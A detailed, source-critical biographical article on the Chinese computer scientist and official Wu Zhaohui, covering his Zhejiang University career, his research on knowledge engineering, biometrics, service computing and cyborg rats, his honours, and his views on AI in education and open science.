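# Wu Zhaohui: from computer scientist at Zhejiang University to Vice Minister of Science and Technology

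## Education and early posts at Zhejiang University, 1984–2015

Wu Zhaohui (吴朝晖, born 1966) is a Chinese computer scientist who was president of Zhejiang University from 2015 to 2022 and a vice minister of science and technology from late 2022 to April 2024. He is now a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Readers outside China probably know him, if at all, from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where he led the Chinese delegation. He spent most of his career at Zhejiang University, which he entered as an undergraduate in 1984 and left as president in 2022.

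### The institutions, and how people move between them

Zhejiang University (ZJU) is a public research university in Hangzhou, in eastern China. *吴朝晖校长通过Nature杂志介绍浙江大学* (2017), the university's notice about an interview Wu gave to the journal Nature, describes ZJU as one of China's oldest and most prestigious comprehensive universities. It also says that Joseph Needham, the British historian of Chinese science, once called ZJU "the Cambridge of the East". The notice is promotional, but ZJU is one of a small group of Chinese universities whose presidents the central authorities choose, which mattered for Wu's later career.

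The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) runs research institutes and also elects eminent scientists as members for life. Membership is the country's highest academic title in science and technology, and more than 1,600 people have held it since 1955, according to *中国科学院第二十二次院士大会* (2026), the news site 科学网's pages on the members' assembly. Members, also called academicians, need not work for the academy. Wu became a member in 2017, while running a university, and did not take a post in the academy's management until 2024. English-language profiles that say he "joined" CAS may refer to either event.

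The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is responsible for science policy. It has one minister and several vice ministers, of whom Wu was one. The ministry is under the State Council, China's cabinet, which announces senior appointments in batches. Xinhua's *China appoints senior officials* (2015) reported a typical batch, which included a new head of the state secrets administration, two deputy commanders of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps and a deputy head of the Hong Kong and Macao office. These notices also include vice ministers and some university presidents.

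Each of these bodies also has a Communist Party organisation alongside its administration. At ZJU different people head the two. Zhejiang University's *University Leadership* lists Ren Shaobo first, as Party secretary and chairman of the University Council. It lists Ma Yanming, the current president, both as a vice chairman of the council and as head of the administration, followed by an executive vice president and the other vice presidents. A ministry, or a body such as CAS, has a Leading Party group, the Party committee that directs the institution. At CAS one person leads both the Party group and the administration. In November 2026 the academy held a meeting to study the results of a Party plenum. 中国科学报's *中国科学院举行学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲报告会* (2026) identifies the speaker, Hou Jianguo, as president and Party secretary, and Wu, who chaired the meeting, as vice president and deputy Party secretary.

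Chinese Academy of Sciences publications translate Wu's Party post into English in two ways. The academy's official biography, *WU Zhaohui* (2024), has "Deputy Secretary" of the Leading Group. The academy's journal, Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences, covered the appointment on page 796 of issue 4 under the English title *Brief Introduction of Wu Zhaohui, Newly Appointed Vice President* (2024), which continues with "Vice Secretary General of the Party Leader Group".

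Both documents give Wu's current post the rank of ministerial level, which is that of a full minister and one step above an ordinary vice minister. In the Chinese system, rank can be more informative than title. Wu's move from the ministry to the academy in 2024 was therefore a promotion, though from abroad it might look like a return to science. The CAS biography also records that Wu was an alternate member of the Party's 19th Central Committee and is one again in the 20th. Alternates attend without a vote and may become full members when a seat falls vacant.

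Moving from university president to vice minister is a smaller step in China than it would be in most countries, because the same authorities fill both jobs. In March 2015 清华大学新闻网, the news site of Tsinghua University in Beijing, announced the university's new president under a headline that named the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly as the appointing bodies. The presidents of about thirty leading universities, including ZJU, already hold vice-ministerial rank, so becoming a vice minister is a lateral move within the same personnel system.

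Wu's move from university president to vice minister was a common one for a scientist of that standing. Zhang Guangjun, then president of Southeast University in Nanjing, became a vice minister of science and technology in November 2021, a year before Wu. Long Teng followed in April 2024. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints new officials* (2024) reports that a single announcement made Long a vice minister, ended Long's presidency of the Beijing Institute of Technology, removed Wu from the ministry and sent Wu to CAS. Long's career closely resembles Wu's. Caixin's *Beijing Appoints New Sci-Tech Vice Minister* (2024) describes a radar expert who had studied and worked at one university for over thirty years and had been its president since May 2022. Wu's own successor at ZJU, the physicist Du Jiangfeng, also left the presidency to become a vice minister, in Du's case of education. Kankanews,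 a Shanghai news site, reported the State Council notice of the change and noted that Du was a CAS member and an alternate member of the Central Committee, two distinctions that Wu also held.

### Degrees, Germany and Arizona

Official sources contain little about Wu's education and early career. The CAS biography lists his birth year, his doctorate in computer science and his title of professor, but no dates of study or early posts. The chronology has to come from other sources, which vary in quality.

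X-MOL's *吴朝晖*, a profile on a website that gathers information about researchers, gives the fullest set of dates. According to the profile, Wu was born in December 1966 in Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, graduated from ZJU's computer science department in 1988 and received a doctorate from ZJU in 1993. The profile does not state where its text comes from. It describes Wu as the serving president of ZJU and as a CAS member elected in 2017, so it must date from between 2017 and 2022, decades after the events. Only the date of the doctorate is easy to check, and TWAS's *Wu Zhaohui*, his entry in The World Academy of Sciences' list of fellows, also gives 1993 and ZJU.

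Later accounts of Wu's life say he entered Zhejiang University in 1984, citing a profile of the new president in the provincial newspaper, Zhejiang Daily. The profile ran on 26 March 2015 under a headline that translates roughly as "one hundred per cent made in Zhejiang University". The 1984 date, when Wu was seventeen, is consistent with a four-year degree that ended in 1988.

A better source for the years between Wu's two degrees is a research profile, *吴朝晖*, on a Chinese site for scientific papers. It refers to its subject throughout as "the applicant", so it looks like text from a grant application that Wu wrote or at least approved. It is undated, and the dated papers listed beneath it stop at 2005. According to the profile, Wu began graduate work in 1988 on knowledge engineering (building programs that reason from stored expert knowledge). He then went to the German Research Center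 for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) to work on distributed AI, wrote a doctoral thesis on how to represent knowledge shared by many computers on a network, and returned to China in 1993.

Wu's stay in Germany fell between 1988 and 1993, probably towards the end of that period, since the account places it after a first piece of graduate work in Hangzhou and treats the 1993 return as the end of Wu's time abroad. Neither the profile nor the TWAS entry gives the month of departure or the length of the stay, but TWAS describes Wu as a "joint PhD student" at DFKI, which means that Wu trained in two countries and received the degree from one. On that reading, the newspaper's "one hundred per cent" is fair for Wu's diplomas but a bit generous for the education as a whole. None of these sources mentions a master's degree, and the dates don't settle whether Wu took one, because five years would have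 been enough for a master's and then a doctorate, or for a doctorate begun directly.

Wu's thesis supervisor is unknown. The research profile mentions that Wu had worked since the late 1980s as the leading participant on his supervisor's grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, but neither the profile nor TWAS nor X-MOL names the supervisor. Pan Yunhe is a possible candidate, but none of these sources confirms it. According to China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, Pan was a professor in ZJU's computer science department through the 1980s, its chairman from 1991 to 1994, and president of the university from 1995 to 2006. He also co-wrote several papers with Wu, including two articles on grid computing from 2003 and 2005. However, those papers appeared ten years or more after Wu's doctorate, and Pan's position in the department does not show that he supervised Wu.

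Wu's other period abroad, a visiting professorship at the University of Arizona, is even harder to date. TWAS lists it as a past post but gives no year, and the title implies that he held it after his doctorate. The research profile covers Germany in some detail but doesn't mention Arizona. The visit may have come after the profile was written, or Wu may have seen no reason to mention it when applying for Chinese research funding.

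### From the laboratory to the president's office

Wu returned home in 1993 and stayed at ZJU. The earliest recorded sign of Wu's independence as a researcher is a grant, won after the return, from the same national foundation that had funded the supervisor's project. The research profile calls it the first national-level project that Wu led. Wu's research from then on is well documented, but there is almost no record of Wu's appointments and promotions. CAS, TWAS and X-MOL all use the title "professor" without saying when ZJU conferred it. The research profile lists Wu as a doctoral supervisor, a status that Chinese universities of the period seldom gave to anyone below full professor. If that label dates from the same time as the text around it, Wu was a full professor by the mid-2000s. The promotion could easily have come several years earlier.

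The dates of Wu's management posts are also uncertain. According to one unofficial account, Wu became assistant to the university president in 2007, "then" vice president, then executive vice president, but it is unclear whether the year applies only to the first post. China Vitae dates the end of Pan's presidency to 2006, so if 2007 is right, Wu joined the university's leadership under a later president. An assistant to the president is a junior member of that leadership. The executive vice president is the senior deputy and comes directly after the president on ZJU's list.

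The career of Lin Jianhua, the chemist who preceded Wu as president of ZJU, shows how these posts normally follow one another. Lin also returned from research abroad in 1993, after working in Stuttgart and Iowa, and rose through the administration of Peking University. The Chinese news site Huanqiu published Lin's full official CV, and a similar document for Wu would settle most of the questions about him.

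| Step | Lin Jianhua | Wu Zhaohui |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate | December 1986 | 1993, according to TWAS and X-MOL |
| Full professor | 1995 | Title confirmed, year unknown |
| Dean of a college | June 1998 to April 2002 | None in the biographies |
| Assistant to the president | April 2001 | 2007, in one unofficial account |
| Vice president | September 2002 | After the assistant post, year unknown |
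| Executive vice president | December 2004 | After the vice presidency, year unknown |
| University president | December 2010, at Chongqing University | March 2015, at ZJU, according to the World Economic Forum |

Lin took a little under ten years to go from assistant to president, and Wu took about eight if the 2007 date is right. That is an ordinary pace, which makes the date plausible but doesn't confirm it. The CAS biography, the TWAS entry, the World Economic Forum's profile and X-MOL's text don't mention a deanship for Wu, though one would be expected, since Lin ran a college before entering the president's office and Wu's subject was among the university's strongest. Short biographies of senior people often leave out early posts, so the omission is only weak evidence that Wu was never a dean.

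Lin's and Wu's careers differ most in where they took place. Lin left Peking University to become a university president in Chongqing, moved to the ZJU presidency in June 2013, and returned to Peking University as its president in February 2015. The authorities appointed Wu to succeed him at ZJU the following month. Apart from periods in Germany and Arizona, Wu had worked only at ZJU.

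## Research and scientific honours

Wu first worked on expert systems, and by 2016 his research had moved to rats with electrodes implanted in their brains. X-MOL has 107 entries for his journal papers from 2001 to 2017, including a few duplicates. He is the first author of 19. On the others he is usually listed near the end, where a laboratory's senior member often appears, so the list is better evidence of his group's work than of his own.

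### From expert systems to shared databases

Wu's graduate work in knowledge engineering produced ZIPE, a tool for building expert systems, written in the programming language C. Such tools have the reasoning machinery built in, so engineers only have to add a specialist's rules for a new subject. According to the research profile, ZIPE was the first C-based tool of its kind in China, but this is the applicant's own claim, and the other biographies don't mention ZIPE.

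After the period at DFKI, Wu wrote a doctoral thesis whose title translates as "a coupled knowledge representation framework". It dealt with how such programs can exchange knowledge over a network, which requires a common representation because each program stores its knowledge in its own form. The profile gives the aim of the thesis but not the mechanism, so it is unclear what the "coupling" consisted of.

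The same problem came back in the early 2000s with databases in place of expert systems. Researchers at the time used the word "grid" for computers and data that many institutions pooled over a network. Suppose that one hospital records prescriptions in a column headed "herb" and another in a column headed "drug_name". A single query will miss half the records unless something connects the two headings. DartGrid, a prototype that Wu built with Chen Huajun and others at ZJU, made the connection in four steps:

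1. Specialists agree on a shared ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the things in the field and how they relate.
2. A set of rules converts the layout of each database into the same formal language as the ontology.
3. Each database's owner defines its contents as a view of the ontology, so that "herb" and "drug_name" both point to one shared concept.
4. The user puts a query to the ontology, and the software translates it for each database.

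The hospitals in this example could keep their databases unchanged. The work is in the first and third steps, where people have to agree on terms and map every database onto them. Wu's group had to do this work in its main application, traditional Chinese medicine. The "unified language system" it helped develop for the field involved 16 groups, most of which had never built a formal ontology. A later version, DartGrid II, applied the method to transport systems.

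The group also used the medical data to look for related genes. In a 2004 paper, Wu, Zhou Xuezhong and colleagues extracted disease names from 50,000 bibliographic records of Chinese medicine, then searched MEDLINE, the American database of biomedical literature, for genes that appeared alongside those diseases. They assumed that genes linked to the same "symptom complex" (a pattern of symptoms that Chinese medicine treats as one condition) would interact biologically. But a gene and a disease can appear in the same abstract for many reasons, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

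### Recognising voices and faces

Wu also studied how computers can confirm a person's identity. In 2001, Dong Xin and Wu tested a method for doing this by voice. It combined a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates how probable a stretch of speech is for a given speaker, with a support vector machine, which learns a boundary that separates one speaker from the rest. They reported "superior performance" on YOHO, a standard collection of recordings, but the abstract gives no figure. Later patents in X-MOL's list address the difficulty such systems have when people sound different because they are angry or upset.

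For faces, the group worked with range data, meaning scans that record the distance to each point on the face. Shape changes less than a photograph does when the light changes or the head turns. In one test Pan Gang, Wu and Pan Yunhe first lined up each new scan roughly, using known features of the human face, and then refined the fit against the stored scan. To compare two surfaces they used a partial Hausdorff distance. The ordinary directed version takes every point on surface A, finds the nearest point on surface B, and keeps the largest of these gaps:

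h(A, B) = max over a in A of (min over b in B of ‖a − b‖)

The partial version uses a lower-ranked gap instead of the largest, so a lock of hair or a hole in the scan does not determine the result.

The system accepts a person if the distance falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold turns away fewer genuine users but lets in more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine attempts rejected equals the share of impostor attempts accepted. On a database of 30 people, the best equal error rate was 3.24%, according to the abstract on the research profile. At that rate, if 1,000 employees each checked in once a day, the system would wrongly refuse about 32 of them daily.

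Thirty people are too few to estimate such a rate precisely. One person in thirty is 3.33%, so a system that always rejected one unusual face and made no mistakes with the other 29 would have a false rejection rate close to the published figure. More scans of the same people would help only a little. One failure among thirty independent people gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 17%. The word "best" also calls for caution, because it suggests that the team tried several settings and reported the one that did well on these faces. A companion paper by Pan Gang and Wu used 120 people and gave more weight to the most distinctive parts of each face, but its abstract does not include an error rate.

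### Service computing and the national programmes

Service computing is the study of how to build large software systems by combining separate online services. A travel site, for example, might use one company's flight search, another's hotel booking and a bank's payment system. The builder has to find suitable services, check that each one's output fits the next one's input, and choose between services that do the same job.

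Wu's group worked on all of these. One of its American patents covers the registration and search of services with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, so that a search for "car" can also find a service described with "automobile". A 2009 paper with Wu as first author dealt with compatibility between services. Other papers described ways to predict how well a service would perform for a new user from the experience of similar users, a method shops also use to recommend books. An X-MOL profile credits Wu with a theoretical model for complex services and with leading development of a software platform that brought "major" economic and social benefits, but gives no figures. It also lists 29 patents across all of Wu's fields, each with Wu as the first-named inventor.

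Much of Wu's research funding came from the state, including grants held by about 2005 from the 863 programme, which funded high technology, and the 973 programme, which funded basic research. The research profile lists these among more than 20 national and international projects in five years. An unofficial account also describes Wu as a chief scientist in the 973 programme and an information-technology expert for the 863 programme. Those would be more senior roles than grant holder, since a chief scientist directs a whole project and an expert advises on a field. The CAS biography and the TWAS entry mention neither role.

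### Rats and computers in mazes

Wu's best-known research is on cyborg intelligence, which joins animal or human brains to computers so that the two perceive, learn or act together. IEEE's *Cyborg Rats and Monkey Mind Control* traces the term to a short 2013 article in the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. Wu, Pan Gang and Zheng Nenggan published an article titled "Cyborg Intelligence" in the magazine that year. Wu and Zheng had used the Chinese term, which translates as "hybrid intelligence", in a 2012 article.

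Talwar and colleagues had already steered a rat with electrodes in 2002, as Brown and Brown (2016) point out in *The promise of cyborg intelligence*. A pulse to the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system, acts as a reward. A pulse to the area that handles the whiskers on one side makes the rat feel as if it has touched something there, and the rat can be trained to turn on that cue. The Hangzhou group added a computer that worked out which pulses to send.

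In 2015 Wang Yueming, Lu Minlong, Wu and four colleagues put a small camera on a rat and used software to look for arrows and human faces in the picture. They trained the software on commands that human operators had given in earlier runs. On commands not used in training, its output matched the operators' choices about 94% of the time for "forward" and 88% for each turn command. Two rats then followed simple routes of one or two turns about as successfully under the software as under a human operator, though such short routes tested steering more than navigation.

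*Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving* (Yu, Pan and colleagues, 2016) set a harder task. Wu is listed last of its eight authors. Six rats ran 14 different mazes once each without help, then ran them again at least four days later with help from a computer. An overhead camera tracked the rat, and the computer worked out which passages were dead ends and whether only one route to the exit remained. The rat received a turn signal when it was about to enter a dead end, when it was going round in a loop, or when the computer had found a path to that one remaining route. Otherwise it went where it liked. A person sent the signals by pressing buttons, following the computer's instructions on a screen.

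With computer assistance, the six rats' average number of steps per maze fell from about 116 to 71, and their average time fell by about 45%. The reduction in steps was statistically significant for five of the six. A maze-solving program alone needed 78 steps, which was not significantly different from the assisted rats. The assisted rats visited fewer separate cells, an average of 52 out of 100, compared with about 60 for both the unassisted rats and the program.

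The order of testing is an obvious weakness, because every rat ran the mazes alone before it ran them with help. Yu and colleagues tried to address this by retesting two rats, first on five new mazes with the order reversed and then on five mazes flipped so that memory would be of little use. The assisted runs still took fewer steps. Brown and Brown accept that the extra tests reduce the problem somewhat, but add that it isn't clear how fully the rats obeyed the signals. They also note that the program working alone differed from the one that guided the rats, which makes it hard to interpret the comparison between the computer alone and the rat and computer together. They are more interested in the use of such animals in psychology. An experimenter could, for instance, steer a rat through a maze and then see whether it can find its own way back.

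Wu is the first of six authors on the other main experiment. *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a computer could speed up a rat's learning over repeated runs, with no person intervening in the steering. The team selected six rats from twelve. Each maze had six left-or-right choices and water at the exit, and a rat ran it eight times.

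On the first run the computer only watched. It then calculated the value of each choice with Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. The exit had a value of 100 and every other point started at zero. Each update moves the value of an action a at a point s towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action at the next point s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

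Here α sets the speed of learning and γ, a number below one, is the discount. If γ were 0.9, the last correct choice would be worth 100, the one before it 90, and the one before that 81. The computer converted these values into pulses to the reward system, so from the second run the rat felt a stronger reward the closer it came to the exit. In other versions of the task, landmarks showed the correct turn, and the rat received a reward when a camera on its head detected one.

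| Maze | Help from the computer | Average runs needed to learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No landmarks | None | 6 |
| No landmarks | Reward that grew towards the exit | 3 |
| Landmarks | None | 5 |
| Landmarks | Constant reward for a landmark | 2 |
| Landmarks | Reward that grew with each landmark | 2 |

Rats in a mask that blocked their sight and whiskers did about as well with the landmark camera as unmasked rats. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the machine can make up for a lost sense. But people had placed the landmarks to mark the correct turn every time, and the computer only had to recognise them. The landmark tests therefore show that a rat will follow an accurate reward signal. The maze without landmarks is better evidence for shared learning, because the computer had to work out the route from the rat's own exploration.

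Even there, the experiment can't separate the information in the pulses from the pulses themselves. Stimulating the reward system might make a rat learn faster wherever the pulses arrive. The usual check is a yoked control, an animal that receives the same pulses at moments unrelated to its own behaviour. The authors acknowledged that they had not run one and left it for future work. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the statistics compare 15 to 18 sessions per condition but only six animals produced them. (The text and the summary table swap the session counts for two of the conditions. The table is probably right, because it gives the lower count to the task that one rat missed after its electrodes broke.)

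Both teams had approval from ethics bodies at Zhejiang University, but the procedures were invasive. Surgeons drilled through the rats' skulls to place the electrodes, and the experimenters withheld water for one day in one study and two in the other so that the rats would work for it. Neither paper discusses an ethical objection, and Brown and Brown's criticisms are all scientific. Yu and colleagues come closest to answering one when they remark that, apart from the three rules, the rats moved "of their own free will". They also planned to vary the strength of the computer's help to avoid "excessive intervention". This would probably not satisfy someone who objects to controlling an animal through its brain at all.

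In *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2016) replaced the human trainer with a camera and a program that adjusted the pulses to the rat's behaviour, and tested the system on three rats. In 2019, *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg’s Continuous Locomotion with Wireless Brain-to-Brain Interface*, which Wu co-wrote, described a person steering a rat by imagining movements while scalp electrodes recorded the person's brain activity. A new control method cut the delay before each command from about 495 to 155 milliseconds. Wu discussed brain-computer intelligence again in a 2023 speech as vice minister.

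These papers mentioned search and rescue more than any other application, but animal navigation is still unreliable for that purpose. A 2026 review, *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal*, cites a best completion rate of 69.23% for one recent pair of navigation algorithms, and notes that the developers of one rat system measured neither its success rate nor its errors.

### Prizes and fellowships

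Most of the dates for Wu's honours come from the TWAS entry, which names the awards but not the work behind them.

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | Work rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | Distinguished Young Scholar | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Unknown |
| 2010 | State Scientific and Technological Progress Award, second prize | State Council | Unknown, possibly service computing |
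| 2011 | Science and Technology Innovation Award | Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation | Unknown |
| 2014 | State Technological Invention Award, second prize | State Council | Unknown |
| 2016 | Innovation Award, first prize | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | Unknown |
| 2017 | Member | CAS | Computer applications |
| 2018 | Fellow, class of 2019 | IEEE | Intelligent service computing |
| 2020 | Fellow | TWAS | Engineering section, no citation |

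Service computing is a reasonable guess for the subject of Wu's 2010 progress award, because the award favours technology in wide use and X-MOL stresses the economic benefits of his service platform. TWAS also mentions best-paper awards from IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. One was probably for a 2016 conference paper on sorting smartphone users by the apps they used. Wu was the sixth of its eight authors.

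Wu may have won the national progress award twice. The research profile lists one such award, a second prize, but its dated papers stop at 2005, five years before the date TWAS gives for the award. The profile is unlikely to have been written much later than 2005, because it lists a provincial grant for outstanding young scientists but not the national one that Wu won that year. X-MOL lists one progress award and one invention award, but it includes only those that Wu won as first contributor, so it would omit an earlier prize for a project that someone else led. The CAS biography mentions the progress award once, without a year, which is consistent with either one award or two. Two is more likely, and the official list of winners before 2005 would settle the question.

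The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected Wu in November 2017. Its official list of new members, *2017年新当选中国科学院院士名单*, places Wu, then 50, in the Division of Information Technical Sciences, with a specialty in computer applications. *CAS Elects New Members and Foreign Members* (2017), in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put the average age of the 61 new members at about 54. Only six joined Wu's division, including two from Zhejiang University, Wu and the materials scientist Yang Deren. The list gives no reasons for any election. Zhejiang University's *Four Professors Newly Elected Chinese Academicians* (2017) highlights Wu's "innovative achievements in cyborg intelligence", but this is the university's description of its own president, not a citation from the academy. Membership also has a political use, since the academy's divisions write dozens of reports a year to advise the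 government.

IEEE, the international engineering association, chose Wu as a fellow the following year for a different part of his research. According to Zhejiang University (2018), IEEE released its class of 2019 on 21 November and cited Wu for "contributions to intelligent service computing". TWAS also records the fellowship, but the CAS biography omits it. IEEE's directory of fellows would have the official wording of the citation.

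## President of Zhejiang University, 2015–2022

Lin Jianhua moved to Peking University on 15 February 2015, after only about twenty months as president of ZJU. Peking University (2015) welcomed him as a reformer but also mentioned "a lot of controversies", including some when he was about to take over at ZJU. It added that he was Peking University's first president in about twenty years who was not a CAS academician. Wu, who succeeded Lin at ZJU, was not a CAS academician at the time either.

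Wu almost certainly took over in late March 2015, less than six weeks after Lin left. Zhejiang Daily ran its profile of ZJU's new president on 26 March, the same day that Tsinghua University announced Qiu Yong's appointment as its president at a meeting. The public notice came two weeks later, on 10 April, when Xinhua reported that the State Council had named four university presidents, including Wu and Qiu. The World Economic Forum also dates Wu's appointment to March, but some online biographies give May, which is later than both the profile and the notice.

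### Plans and results

Wu described his plans for the university in an interview in Nature on 19 January 2017, the year of ZJU's 120th anniversary. The interview is closer to publicity than journalism. Zhejiang University's *A look into ZJU's plan to world-class university* (2017) calls it part of "a profile feature" on the university, and the questions ("How do you drive innovation at ZJU?") let him promote it. The interview is still useful as a record of what Wu wanted people to think ZJU was aiming for.

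In the English version, Wu mentions a three-step plan for ZJU to be "consistently listed among the top in world university rankings" but does not explain the steps. They appear only in the Chinese version that Zhejiang University published with it:

1. By 2020, ZJU would join the world's first-class universities.
2. By 2035, it would have a secure place among them.
3. By 2050, it would be near the front of the group.

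Wu doesn't mention rankings when he sets out these steps in Chinese. Anyone can check a ranking, but neither version defines "first-class". It is hard to see how ZJU could have missed the 2020 goal. The final date matches that of the government's Double First Class Initiative, which funds selected universities and disciplines and aims for a world-leading system by mid-century.

The translation also changed at least one statistic. The English version reads that ZJU has "sent out more than 8,000 teachers and students for exchange", which sounds like a running total, but the Chinese text gives more than 8,000 trips abroad by staff and students in 2016.

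Three years later Wu reported some results in an opinion article for Times Higher Education, *A renewed Double First Class initiative will help Chinese universities better engage* (Wu, 2020). He wrote that ZJU's research funding had passed 5 billion yuan (about £570 million) in 2019, 52% more than in 2015, which implies a 2015 figure of about 3.3 billion. More than 1.5 billion yuan a year came from industry. ZJU had recruited over 900 "top-notch" researchers, and the number of its professors on the data company Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers had risen from 4 to 23.

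These are large increases, but they don't show how much Wu's decisions contributed. According to the same article, the number of mainland universities in the top 300 of at least one major ranking rose from 17 to 27 between 2015 and 2019. ZJU improved while the government was paying to improve the whole system. A fairer test would compare ZJU with similarly funded universities, which Wu did not do.

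None of these accounts contains criticism of Wu's presidency, but the university or Wu himself wrote nearly all of them. Peking University was more candid about Lin, even in a friendly notice.

### A campus that Wu inherited

ZJU's international campus in Haining, a city near Hangzhou, opened on 21 October 2017, two and a half years into Wu's term. It was an achievement of those years, although the idea was not Wu's. In 2020, he cited the campus as an example of the university's "global openness".

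Zhejiang University's *News in Brief* (2014) reports that by November 2014, under Lin, designers were working on the project's construction drawings and ZJU had applied to the provincial government for permission to open a joint institute with the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. The two universities had already signed the institute's charter. On 12 November Lin met the head of the Illinois campus, Phyllis Wise, in Chicago to discuss how the institute would teach and hire staff.

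Wu's administration had to finish the buildings and get the partnerships running. By the time of the Nature interview, ZJU had joint institutes with Illinois and the University of Edinburgh. Wu did not list the University of Notre Dame, which was discussing a college of arts and sciences with ZJU in 2014.

Other foreign agreements were smaller. In October 2017, for instance, Wu attended the signing of a memorandum with Harvard University on a shared mapping platform for academic work on China, according to Zhejiang University.

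### Brain science and AI

Wu had a stronger personal connection to ZJU's programme on the brain and AI, which followed a series of national plans. China's State Council issued a development plan for AI in July 2017, and the Ministry of Education produced one for universities in April 2018. The ministry presented its plan at ZJU on 8 June, with Wu among the guests, according to its account in *MOE holds press conference to present action plan on promoting AI* (2018).

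The ministry wanted universities to have the right research and teaching structures by 2020, to produce a fair share of the world's most important AI breakthroughs by 2025, and to help put China in first place by 2030. One of its research priorities was "human-machine intelligence synergy", which is close to Wu's field. More than 30 experts from 26 universities had worked on the plan for nine months. The ministry thanked Pan Yunhe, Wu's former co-author, for advising on it, but mentioned Wu only as a guest.

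ZJU launched its own programme three months later, on 14 September. Zhejiang University's *University launches the "Intelligence Convergence"* (2018) gives two reasons for it: AI can help neuroscientists work out how the brain's structures relate to its functions, and a better understanding of human cognition can help engineers build more capable machines. The programme was to bring together researchers from fields including neuroscience, computer science, psychology, nanomaterials and clinical medicine. The university expected the research to have uses in treating brain disease, in education and in running cities.

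This was the first project in Innovation 2030, a university-wide research framework. By May 2020 ZJU had announced eight such projects, on subjects including quantum science, the oceans and precision medicine.

Wu later described Innovation 2030 as a central part of the university's strategy, and a president would normally have to approve a programme of that size, though the launch notice does not name him. The programme's first project covered connecting brains to computers, the subject of rat experiments that Wu's group had published two years earlier. ZJU was already strong in the field, which was a good academic reason to start there. But the notice gives no budget, so it is impossible to tell how much money went to the president's own speciality, or whether another field had a better claim to go first.

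Wu also took part in the programme's discussions, giving a keynote speech in April 2019 on consciousness from a computer science perspective, alongside the neuroscientist Duan Shumin and the philosopher Ni Liangkang. That August, after further discussions, the university published a list of ten open questions (Zhejiang University, *The 10 big questions concerning “Consciousness, the Brain and Artificial Intelligence”*, 2019).

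Six of the questions are about minds in general, such as how the brain makes decisions and what the biological basis of learning is. The other four concern machines:

- whether "artificial consciousness" is possible
- how a machine could understand human emotions
- what "strong AI", meaning AI with general abilities, could take from human psychology, especially from people's ability to learn from very few examples
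- whether joining a brain to a computer could produce superintelligence

The last of these is the closest to Wu's research. The university's experts reasoned that biological and machine intelligence have different strengths, so a system that combined them well might outperform both. They thought the main difficulty would be connecting the two. None of the ten questions is about whether people could control such a system, or whether anyone should build it. Safety was therefore not among the programme's headline questions four years before Wu went to Bletchley Park. Experts from five disciplines drew up the list together, so it isn't a statement of Wu's personal views.

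On 1 September 2020, ZJU and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, presented Darwin Mouse, a "brain-like" computer. Such machines calculate with artificial neurons that send each other brief pulses, roughly as nerve cells do. The Hangzhou municipal government's *World's largest brain-like computer developed in Zhejiang* (2020) gives its size as 120 million artificial neurons and nearly 100 billion connections, spread over 792 chips that ZJU had designed. The researchers used it to control robots in a simulated rescue.

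The claim that Darwin Mouse is the world's largest is based only on its number of neurons, which is a poor measure of what a computer can do. Hangzhou's account credits a joint research team and doesn't mention Wu, so the project is better evidence of the university's interests than of Wu's decisions as president.

### Wu on AI and education

Most of Wu's recorded remarks about AI during his presidency were about teaching. In China Daily's *Harness digital tech for tangible results* (9 November 2018), he argued that digital technology could narrow gaps in access to education, because online courses can cross borders and reach more students per teacher. He expected a "new human-machine collaboration system in education", with personalised learning and interactive teaching software.

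On 16 May 2019, Wu gave a speech called "The Learning Revolution in the Era of Augmented Intelligence" at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Education, which had over 300 participants from 110 countries. "Augmented intelligence" usually means machines that extend what people can do rather than replace them. According to Zhejiang University's *President WU speaks at the International Conference on AI and Education* (2019), Wu told the audience that AI was moving the world "from Education 1.0 to Learning 2.0". The slogan suggests a change of emphasis from what institutions teach to how people learn.

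These speeches and Wu's maze experiments share the idea of extending human intelligence, but progress in a classroom is much harder to measure than the number of steps a rat takes in a maze. In a 2020 article for Times Higher Education, Wu recommended "human-machine symbiosis" in universities in a single sentence, alongside lifelong learning and better interaction between teachers and students. He did not explain what it would involve or how a university could tell whether it worked.

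During the pandemic, Wu wrote an article for the anniversary issue of IAU Horizons, the magazine of the International Association of Universities. ZJU republished it on 9 December 2020 as *President WU Zhaohui shares his vision for new paradigms of higher education*. In it, he wrote that Covid-19 had made the world "fully aware of the power of artificial intelligence". ZJU had moved its teaching online that year, as part of what may have been "the world's largest remote learning experiment", according to the World Economic Forum's summary of another of Wu's articles.

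### Open science

Wu's other public cause was open science, the practice of making research papers, data and methods freely available. He began his World Economic Forum article on the subject, *Why the world needs to embrace open science*, with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. By early 2020, before the full effects of the pandemic, the world was not on course to meet them. In response, Wu proposed that universities communicate science much more widely, to give the public access to knowledge and to strengthen the authority of research.

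He returned to the subject in Shanghai on 1 November 2021, at a forum of university presidents that ZJU co-hosted. Zhejiang University's *WLA University Presidents Forum highlights Open Science for a sustainable future* (2021) reports that Wu urged research universities to adopt open science in all their activities so that the world could reach the goals sooner. He wanted "to build societal consensus and forge a supportive culture". As examples, he cited ZJU's work on major global problems, its efforts to bring laboratory results into daily life, and its foreign partnerships.

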